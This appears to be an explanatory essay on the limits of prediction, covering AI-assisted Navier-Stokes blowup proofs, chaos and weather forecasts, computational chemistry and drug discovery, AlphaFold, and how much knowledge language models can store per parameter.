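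Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction always keeps a flow smooth. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a weaker kind of solution, which need not be smooth, exists for all time, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains. He could not rule out that the speed somewhere in the fluid becomes infinite after a finite time.

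On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours.

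The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force stirs it. A vortex forms, becoming narrower and faster as fluid spirals inwards and escapes along its axis. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes the vortex's size in terms of $\tau$, the time left before the breakdown. The radius shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$ and the height like $\tau^{1/2-h}$, where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, so the volume shrinks like $\tau^{3/2-h}$. The speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it shrinks like $\tau^{1/2-3h}$. The energy in the vortex therefore falls to zero while its speed goes to infinity.

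It is easy to describe a flow that speeds up without limit and then define the outside force as whatever the equation requires. The hard part is to keep that force finite. The agents did this by adding rings of small, rapidly varying pulses around the vortex. The pulses carry momentum from one region to another, which cancels the part of the required force that would otherwise become infinite. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) is a later, more readable version of the argument.

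The force is so contrived that many specialists thought OpenAI had answered the wrong question. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can never work without such a force. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster answered the question the specialists cared about. Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* how they made heavy use of AI to prove that the equations can break down with no outside force. They first computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

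No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing a real fluid before the speed they predict becomes infinite. They treat a fluid as continuous, but a small enough vortex contains too few molecules for this to make sense. The equations are an emergent law in which one number, the viscosity, replaces the details of countless molecular collisions. It took about two centuries to prove that this law can contradict what people know about fluids.

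The proofs have not made turbulence any easier to forecast. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, an engineer told Kovac that the September result changes "not much" for his field. He said a new aircraft can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of this goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software is so poor.

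A rough calculation shows why no existing computer can simulate every swirl in the air around a large airliner's wing. The Reynolds number, $R$, compares a flow's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it. Andrey Kolmogorov argued in 1941 that the smallest swirls in a turbulent flow are about $R^{3/4}$ times smaller than the largest. A simulation that includes all of them in three dimensions therefore needs about $R^{9/4}$ grid points. For the wing, $R$ is about $10^8$, so the simulation needs about $10^{18}$ points. Storing the velocity and pressure at each one would take about 32 billion gigabytes, far more memory than any existing computer has. Engineers instead replace the small swirls with approximations, which they have to check against experiments.

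### What better measurements buy

A simulation also needs a starting point. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting point grow exponentially, at least until they become large. If the error is $e_0$ at first, then after time $t$ it is about

$$e(t) = e_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how chaotic the system is. Suppose a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

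$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{E}{e_0}$$

Measuring ten times as accurately cuts $e_0$ to a tenth and increases $t$ by $(\ln 10)/\lambda$. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, gives a simple example in which a number is replaced every second by its square minus 1.9. If the starting value is wrong by one ten-billionth, a forecast stays accurate for 49 seconds. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds, a gain of only about four seconds for each tenfold improvement.

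Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day and start at a thousandth of the size that makes the forecast useless. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Over 30 days the errors would double another twenty times, so the initial measurements would have to be about a million times more accurate.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the situation is worse, because errors grow faster in smaller features of the weather. An error in a thunderstorm can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. In an idealised turbulent flow, halving the size of a feature multiplies the time errors take to spread to the next size up by about 0.63. If the largest step takes five days, the steps below it take 3.2 days, 2 days, 1.3 days and so on. The endless series adds up to only 13.5 days. Under Lorenz's assumptions,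 even measurements of unlimited accuracy could not extend a forecast beyond that.

### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Earlier researchers supported this limit by estimating that cutting errors in the starting data to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) cite this estimate in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* but challenge the limit.

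Researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that learned from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less error than the originals, and at least 77% less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the data using 32 days of weather. These forecasts had detectable skill out to 33 days and practically useful skill out to 27.5 days.

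The forecasts tuned on only 14 days are better evidence than the 33-day figure, which came from tuning on nearly all of the days being forecast. With 14 days of tuning, the forecasts remained more accurate than the originals until about day 30, so the adjustments also helped with weather that was not used in the tuning.

It is less clear how much of this is about the atmosphere. An adjustment can correct a mistake in the starting data or cancel out a fault in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted data, so this comparison probably understates how much the data improved.

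GraphCast is chaotic, and its errors double about once a day, but it lacks the faster error growth at small scales that Lorenz's argument depends on. The version in the study uses a grid of one degree, or roughly 110 kilometres, and does not represent thunderstorms. A sceptic could therefore call it the wrong tool for testing his argument. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared its forecasts with the real weather, which includes thunderstorms, and suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. Even if they are right, forecasters can't use the method, because it requires knowing the weather they are trying to forecast. The experiment suggests that starting data good enough for a month-long forecast may exist, but nobody knows how to find them in time.

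### What a superintelligence could not forecast

Chaos matters for forecasts about AI because people often assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could do almost anything far better than humans. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question whether there is always much headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one. They say headroom can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They argue that many forecasts of chaotic systems are this hard.

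Their argument would hold even with perfect instruments, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty in the position and speed of any object, and chaos can amplify it to visible size. A billiard ball that travels about a metre between collisions with other balls has a quantum uncertainty after a second of around $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$ metres, less than a fiftieth of the width of a proton. Each collision multiplies an error by roughly the distance travelled divided by the ball's radius, or about 35. After ten collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball, and even Laplace's intellect couldn't predict which ball would be hit next if it had to take its starting data from measurements.

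Heninger and Johnson qualify their argument in several ways. Statistics are often predictable even when particular events are not, so a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next summer can still say how often it usually rains. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, and that there is ample room for improvement in many other tasks. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they treat its role in the brain as an open question.

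*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same mathematics. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict and plan, and infers that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people. This doesn't follow, because proving a theorem or finding a bug doesn't require forecasting a chaotic system, and AI systems have improved greatly at both. The paper also concedes that a small lead can be decisive, as when a trader sees prices a few seconds before anyone else.

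A planner can also manage without long forecasts by acting and then measuring again. Chaos can even help, because a tiny, well-chosen push has large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to steer an old spacecraft with little fuel left past the Moon several times and on to a comet. Its operators tracked it and corrected its course as it flew, so they never needed to predict the whole route exactly at the start.

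### Limits on storage and computation

Physical law also limits how much any system can store and calculate. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived a maximum for the information inside a sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$. In bits, it is

$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. By Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$, one kilogram of matter has about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules of energy. If it fits into a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, it can hold at most about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Bekenstein based his argument on black holes, and physicists have since proved versions of the bound within quantum field theory.

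Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) derives the corresponding limit on speed. A system with energy $E$ can change from one fully distinct state to another at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ times per second, or about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second for one kilogram. Nobody knows how to build a computer near this limit, since all its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe, leaving gravity aside, can store about $10^{90}$ bits and has performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang.

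An AI system is a physical object, so whatever it knows at any moment is finite. No computer inside the universe could be Laplace's intellect, because it could not store a complete record of itself and everything else. But this storage limit does not restrict how much there is to know. A table with one bit for each setting of 300 on-off switches would need about twice as many bits as Lloyd estimates the universe can store. Any system that can answer questions about all those settings must therefore calculate many of its answers as needed, and its method can matter more than its hardware. Factoring RSA-896 by trial division would have taken over a trillion times more steps than the universe could have carried out so far, but the number field sieve made the job manageable.

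## Chemistry: one equation and too many molecules

The laws that physicists trust for everyday matter also govern every chemical reaction. In April 1929, three years after Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for electrons and nuclei, Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the resulting equations were much too complicated to solve. In the same passage, which a University of Rochester lecture reproduces, he called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation. Chemists have been developing such methods ever since.

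### Counting the arrangements of electrons

An orbital is a pattern in space that an electron can occupy. Electrons have one of two spins, up or down, and each orbital has room for one of each. Suppose a molecule has ten spin-up and ten spin-down electrons, and a chemist allows them 20 orbitals. The spin-up electrons can fill 10 of the 20 orbitals in 184,756 ways, and so can the spin-down electrons. The formula in *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) multiplies the two numbers:

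$$\binom{20}{10}^2 = 184{,}756^2 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{10}$$

In quantum mechanics, the electrons' state is a weighted combination of all these arrangements, so an exact calculation has to find about 34 billion weights. A large computer can do that. Doubling the electrons and orbitals, to 20 electrons of each spin in 40 orbitals, gives about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ arrangements. Storing their weights, at eight bytes each, would take about 150 billion terabytes.

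Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, reported what was then the largest exact calculation of this kind, for a single magnesium atom. The atom's 12 electrons can be arranged in about $10^{15}$ ways among 100 places (counting spin). The calculation took 8.6 hours on a supercomputer with 192,000 processor cores. Even this answer is exact only for the 100 places the researchers chose, because a real electron has infinitely many.

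### What approximations achieve

Most of the arrangements contribute little to the energy. Propane, the gas in camping stoves, has $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ of them in one very simple model, and researchers had calculated its energy exactly by including every one. In *Go Green*, Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) got almost the same energy with a fraction of the computation, using a program that searches for the few arrangements that contribute significantly.

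Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, attributes much of chemists' success to locality. The far end of a molecule rarely has much effect on an atom at the near end, even though quantum mechanics allows distant particles to be closely linked. Chemists can therefore reason about one part of a molecule at a time, and programs can use the same simplification.

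The most widely used shortcut is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the huge list of weights with the electron density, a single number for each point in space. For common versions, computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so twice as many electrons take about eight times as long. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the formula for one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional. They have had to approximate it for over 60 years, and users now choose from hundreds of approximations.

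Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error that size in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about five. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network called Skala, trained to supply the missing term. The current version was trained on about 400,000 accurately calculated energy differences. Its average error on a standard set of tests is 2.8 kcal/mol, which is lower than that of the leading versions of DFT at the same level of computation and at the next level up. But an error that size in a barrier would still make the predicted speed wrong by a factor of more than 100.

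A harder case is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows about $4 \times 10^{35}$ arrangements. Some researchers had suggested that no ordinary computer could handle this model, and it became a standard benchmark for quantum computers. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within roughly 1 kcal/mol.

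They succeeded because they noticed that the cluster's low-energy states are mostly simple, though very numerous. Even a simplified picture has 78,750 ways to assign the spins and charges. The team ranked candidates with hundreds of calculations that needed relatively little computing power, and used more accurate methods only on the best ones. The final figure is partly extrapolated, since the best energy from one of the two main methods was still almost 9 kcal/mol higher. Several candidates for the lowest state also had energies too close to tell which was lowest, so the cluster's electronic structure remains uncertain.

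Quantum computers may eventually do better, but they won't necessarily be cheaper. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares the likely costs for seven chemical systems. Even if a quantum computer cost only $7,000 an hour, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of them. The result for the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, depends on which method the ordinary computer uses.

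### What complexity theory proves about the hard cases

QMA, the quantum counterpart of the class NP, consists of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) proves that estimating the lowest energy of electrons in a given set of orbitals is as hard as any problem in QMA. So no fast method works in every case, even on a quantum computer, unless quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in QMA, which few specialists believe.

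This result is about the worst cases, and the ones in the proof are artificial. They contain no atomic nuclei, and the proof builds the difficulty into oddly shaped orbitals. O'Gorman and colleagues left open whether the problem is still hard for real molecules and well-chosen orbitals. Chan conjectures that for most molecules, only finding a good starting state might take a very large amount of computation, and that the computation needed to improve the answer from there grows moderately with the size of the molecule. The work on the FeMo-cofactor fits this description, but it is only one example.

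### Does hard chemistry rule out runaway intelligence?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the novelist Ramez Naam uses the difficulty of chemistry to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. He points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the subject is still hard. The fastest approximate methods take about $N^2$ steps for a system of size $N$.

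Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ also takes $N^2$ units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work in the same time, but its successor will be only $\sqrt{2}$ times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and the total approaches

$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \cdots = 2$$

So under this assumption self-improvement stops at one further doubling.

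The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replied that the argument depends on four doubtful premises: that most important tasks are computationally hard, that a better agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems, that this brings only slightly greater rewards, and that those rewards have little effect in the long run. Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people often need only a good answer in a typical case. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest tour of a large set of cities, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest.

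Small advantages can add up. In Gwern's example, a chess program that wins 94% of its games against the world champion wins 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI system could also use more hardware or make copies of itself. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

Naam's ceiling depends on the assumption that each AI starts its design from scratch and has the same amount of time. If each one instead continues from its predecessor's work, the same $N^2$ rule gives steady growth with no ceiling, because the work needed for each further unit of intelligence rises only as fast as the designer's ability. Steady growth is still not an explosion, and the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. Gwern's reply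 refutes the claim that complexity theory rules out an explosion but gives little reason to expect one. Neither essay measures how hard it is to improve an AI system, and we can infer little about that from how much computation it takes to simulate molecules.

### How many drug-like molecules are there?

Calculating the properties of one molecule is only part of the problem, because there are so many molecules. In 1996 Regine Bohacek, Colin McMartin and Wayne Guida estimated how many could be drugs. Most drugs taken as pills have molecules that weigh less than about 500 times as much as a hydrogen atom, which leaves room for roughly 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur, plus hydrogen. Allowing for branches and up to four rings, they arrived at about $10^{63}$ molecules, which chemists usually quote as $10^{60}$. A crude calculation shows why the number is so large. If a chemist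 builds a molecule one atom at a time, with 100 options at each step (which element, which kind of bond, and where to attach it), 30 steps give $100^{30} = 10^{60}$ possibilities.

The estimate is very uncertain. In 2013 Pavel Polishchuk, Timur Madzhidov and Alexandre Varnek extrapolated from a computer-generated list of plausible molecules and got only about $10^{33}$. That list, which Jean-Louis Reymond's group in Bern had published the year before, contains 166 billion molecules with up to 17 atoms, not counting hydrogen. The largest registry of substances that chemists have reported has a few hundred million entries. Nobody could make every possible molecule in any case. If there are $10^{60}$, a collection with one molecule of each would weigh about 400,000 times as much as the Sun.

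A good predictor may not need to examine every molecule, just as the checkers proof did not have to examine every position. Suppose a molecule consists of three pieces, with 10,000 choices for each. There are $10^{12}$ combinations, but if the pieces contribute independently, testing each piece separately takes only 30,000 trials. In 2022 Vsevolod Katritch's group used a similar idea to search 11 billion molecules that a supplier could make on request. They first tested partial molecules in a computer model of the target protein, then built up only the promising ones. A third of the molecules they ordered worked in the laboratory, and the search used about a hundredth as much computing as a more conventional one. The shortcut fails when the pieces interact strongly, and chemists know many cases in which moving a single atom ruins a drug.

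Prediction errors also matter more in a huge search space. Suppose one molecule in a million works, and a predictor accepts all of those but also one in a thousand of the others. It would reduce a billion candidates to about a million, of which only 1,000 work. Luise and colleagues report that computer searches often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

### AlphaFold

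Proteins are the best-known case where prediction has succeeded without exhaustive search. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Naam had listed protein folding among the problems that remained unsolved after decades of growth in computing. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about $10^{300}$ shapes. Yet proteins fold within milliseconds, which is too fast to try every shape, so their energy must guide them towards the right one.

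DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with what it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment. In a 2020 prediction contest, its median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

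These predictions still need checking. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the parts that AlphaFold rated most reliable with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10% of them. AlphaFold 2 also gives only a static snapshot of a protein, as Hassabis says in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Some proteins switch between two quite different shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on these proteins. AlphaFold predicted both shapes for only 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data, and for one of seven that were not.

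Drug designers also need to know how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Chan explains that this is hard to calculate from the basic equations because binding strength is a small difference between large effects that nearly cancel, including the constant jostling of the protein and the water around it. Simulating enough of this motion takes about 100 million energy calculations. To finish in a day, a computer would have to do each one in about a millisecond, and DFT on a whole protein takes far longer than that.

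AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, but not how strongly they bind. Boltz-2, released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, also estimates binding strength. Its developers report that it approaches the accuracy of the detailed simulations and is at least 1,000 times faster. Microsoft's BioEmu, also from 2025, predicts the range of shapes a protein moves through. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult set of unfamiliar protein–drug pairs, but it did not publish how the system works.

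It is less clear that such programs have learned the physics of binding. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered the site where a protein normally holds the molecule ATP, so that ATP should no longer bind there. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still mostly placed ATP there. Like KataGo when it faced rings of stones, they had learned what usually happens and did poorly on a case that their training data hardly covered.

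### Hassabis's conjecture

In his lecture, Hassabis proposed that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently find and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature". If he is right, combinatorial explosions in nature are rarely a serious obstacle, because there is almost always some structure that a neural network can use to guide its search.

Hassabis gives his reason in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Natural things have survived a selection process he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped proteins, weather shaped mountains, and gravity shaped the orbits of planets. The results are not random, so they should have patterns to learn. He also names possible exceptions, such as factoring large numbers and chaotic systems.

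The argument works well for proteins, since a protein that didn't fold reliably would usually be of little use to its organism. But it doesn't cover most drug-like molecules, because no natural process has made them, let alone selected them. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* raises a different objection, that nature is quantum mechanical. A quantum computer obeys the laws of nature, and a large enough one could factor numbers that no known method can factor on an ordinary computer. Hassabis could reply that nature doesn't build quantum computers by itself, but then the conjecture would exclude patterns that people can generate with natural materials.

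In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram regards computational irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do for science, since there may be no shortcut to predicting what a system will do even when its rules are known. Hassabis told Fridman that a computer could probably simulate such systems step by step efficiently enough. That is true of a small cellular automaton, but simulating air around a wing or electrons in a large molecule this way takes too much computation.

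The conjecture also doesn't remove the need for observation. Hassabis says he looks for problems with a huge number of combinations, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Biologists had spent decades collecting the structures that AlphaFold learned from, and Hassabis told Manyika that this was "just about enough data". No comparable data exists yet for whole cells, which he hopes to simulate eventually.

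### When do more combinations give better ones?

Economists have studied a more general form of the same question, because many inventions combine older ideas. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) starts from the number of possible pairs of ideas, which is 4,950 for 100 ideas and 499,500 for 1,000. If even a small fixed share of pairs produces a useful new idea, the supply of possible ideas eventually grows faster than any constant percentage rate. Weitzman concluded that people would run out of time and money to develop ideas long before they ran out of ideas.

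A larger supply of ideas does not guarantee that the best one is better. Charles Jones examined this in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), which treats a recipe as any combination of ingredients and its quality as a random draw. If people have tried $N$ recipes, the best one so far has a quality of roughly $x$, where a single recipe has a $1/N$ chance of beating $x$. How quickly $x$ rises as $N$ grows depends on how rare very good recipes are. The table compares the best of $10^{60}$ recipes with the best of $10^{10}$.

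| How quality varies | The best of $N$ grows like | Best of $10^{60}$ compared with best of $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| It has a ceiling | it levels off | slightly better at most |
| Bell curve | $\sqrt{\ln N}$ | 2.6 times as far above average |
| Exponential: each extra unit is equally hard to gain | $\ln N$ | 6 times as good |
| Power law: twice the quality is a quarter as common | $\sqrt{N}$ | $10^{25}$ times as good |

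Jones was most interested in the exponential case. A cook with $K$ ingredients can make $2^K$ recipes by including or leaving out each one, and the logarithm of $2^K$ is proportional to $K$. So the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though outstanding recipes are very rare. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

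This assumes that somebody finds the best recipe. With only 200 ingredients there are about $10^{60}$ recipes, as many as the higher estimate for drug-like molecules, and no one can try them all. A good predictor makes it possible to judge far more of them. How much that helps depends on the quality being improved, and some qualities have a limit. In 1999 Irwin Kuntz and colleagues found that small molecules bind more strongly to proteins as they get bigger, but the gains mostly stop after about 15 atoms. Beyond that point, a drug designer gains more from finding the right protein to target than from searching for an even tighter fit.

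### What only a trial can show

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company went from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months, and its chemists had to make fewer than 80 molecules.

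Testing the drug has taken much longer. Insilico first gave it to healthy volunteers in late 2021. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 who took the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because these groups are small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

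AI may be better at designing molecules than at choosing diseases and targets. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed clinical trial results for drugs that companies had discovered with AI. In Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the average rate. Ten results are too few to be sure, but a well-made molecule cannot help patients if the protein it blocks matters little in their disease.

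In principle, the effect of a drug on a patient follows from Schrödinger's equation and the state of every atom in the patient's body. Nobody has a record of that state, and patients differ. Detecting rare side effects takes many patients. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once. A better model could help doctors decide which harms to look for, but it would have to be tested on patients before it could replace a trial.

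On 9 September 2026 Insilico gave rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. That would be around 2030, roughly a decade after the AI system designed the molecule.

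## The written record: how much of it language models hold

When researchers publish a drug trial's results, they add facts to the written record that nobody could have calculated. A system that needs such facts has to store them or look them up. The record is finite at any moment, and large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word in trillions of words of it. Researchers have measured how much of it the models retain.

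### Bits per parameter

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to show how many it needs. Suppose a model must answer $F$ questions, each with $V$ possible answers, and the answers follow no pattern. There are $V^F$ possible answer sheets. If each parameter takes up $b$ bits, $W$ parameters have at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, and each setting produces only one answer sheet. A model that can learn any answer sheet therefore needs

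$$2^{bW} \geq V^F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W \geq \frac{F \log_2 V}{b}$$

A birthday carries about 8.5 bits of information, so a model needs at least 530,000 parameters of 16 bits each to store the birthdays of a million people. A much smaller model could produce a million products in a multiplication table, because they follow a rule.

Trained models store far less than 16 bits per parameter. To measure this, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and trained models on short biographies of them. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together carry 47.6 bits. They calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict these details as well as it did. When the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After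 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models trained on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a model gives a string probability $p$, a compression program can use the model to shorten it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the saving measures how much of the string the model has memorised. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of strings, and the reported figure is the level at which the total saving stopped rising.

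Neither study isolates the reason for the difference, but two explanations are likely. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and find a fact from a person's name in many different wordings, which takes up capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li do not count. Morris and colleagues also trained their models for much longer. About 36,000 strings are enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model, and their training schedule would show it each string about 57,000 times.

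Later measurements vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested how well models memorise random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a small set of parameters added to a finished model can memorise.

| What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | Morris and colleagues |
| Biographies, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
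| Random strings, in added parameters | at least 2 | *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* |
| Biographies, each fact met 100 times | 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Random labels | 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

### Comparing a model with an encyclopedia

A fairly small model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or about 25 billion bits at 3.6. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English textbooks would add fewer than 16 billion more. They believe all this text contains less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so one such model could hold it. This estimate depends on there being less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which is an educated guess.

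Storing the exact wording would take more. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information for a reader who has seen the text before it. At that rate, the wording of Wikipedia alone comes to roughly 25 billion bits.

Language models train on more than encyclopedias. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, the models stored only a twentieth as much about people whose details appeared 100 times in training. When a marker was added to the useful text, much like a website's name at the top of each page, the models stored half as much as they had without the useless text.

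Training sets are also far larger than any model's capacity. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store only about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each passage and begins to learn patterns that also help with new text. Limited capacity may therefore be part of why language models learn anything more general than their training text.

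### Why each further gain costs more

Common facts appear in thousands of documents and rare ones in a handful. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how well models recall rare facts, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Typical questions ask when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientite works on. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li excluded a few models of undisclosed size because one of them had helped to set the levels. Among the rest of that group, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest, at 83%. Leading models answered only 22–28% of the most obscure questions correctly, and Li suspects some of those answers were lucky guesses.

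The steady 16 points come partly from the test's design. Li assigned questions to levels by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, then averaged the levels, which tends to produce a straight line. But in 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues had found a similar relation for rare facts, using questions not selected this way.

Developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning ability into a model of a given size, and one estimate is that the size needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, knowledge scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li found that across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can evidently compress skills, but not facts such as the founding dates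 of museums.

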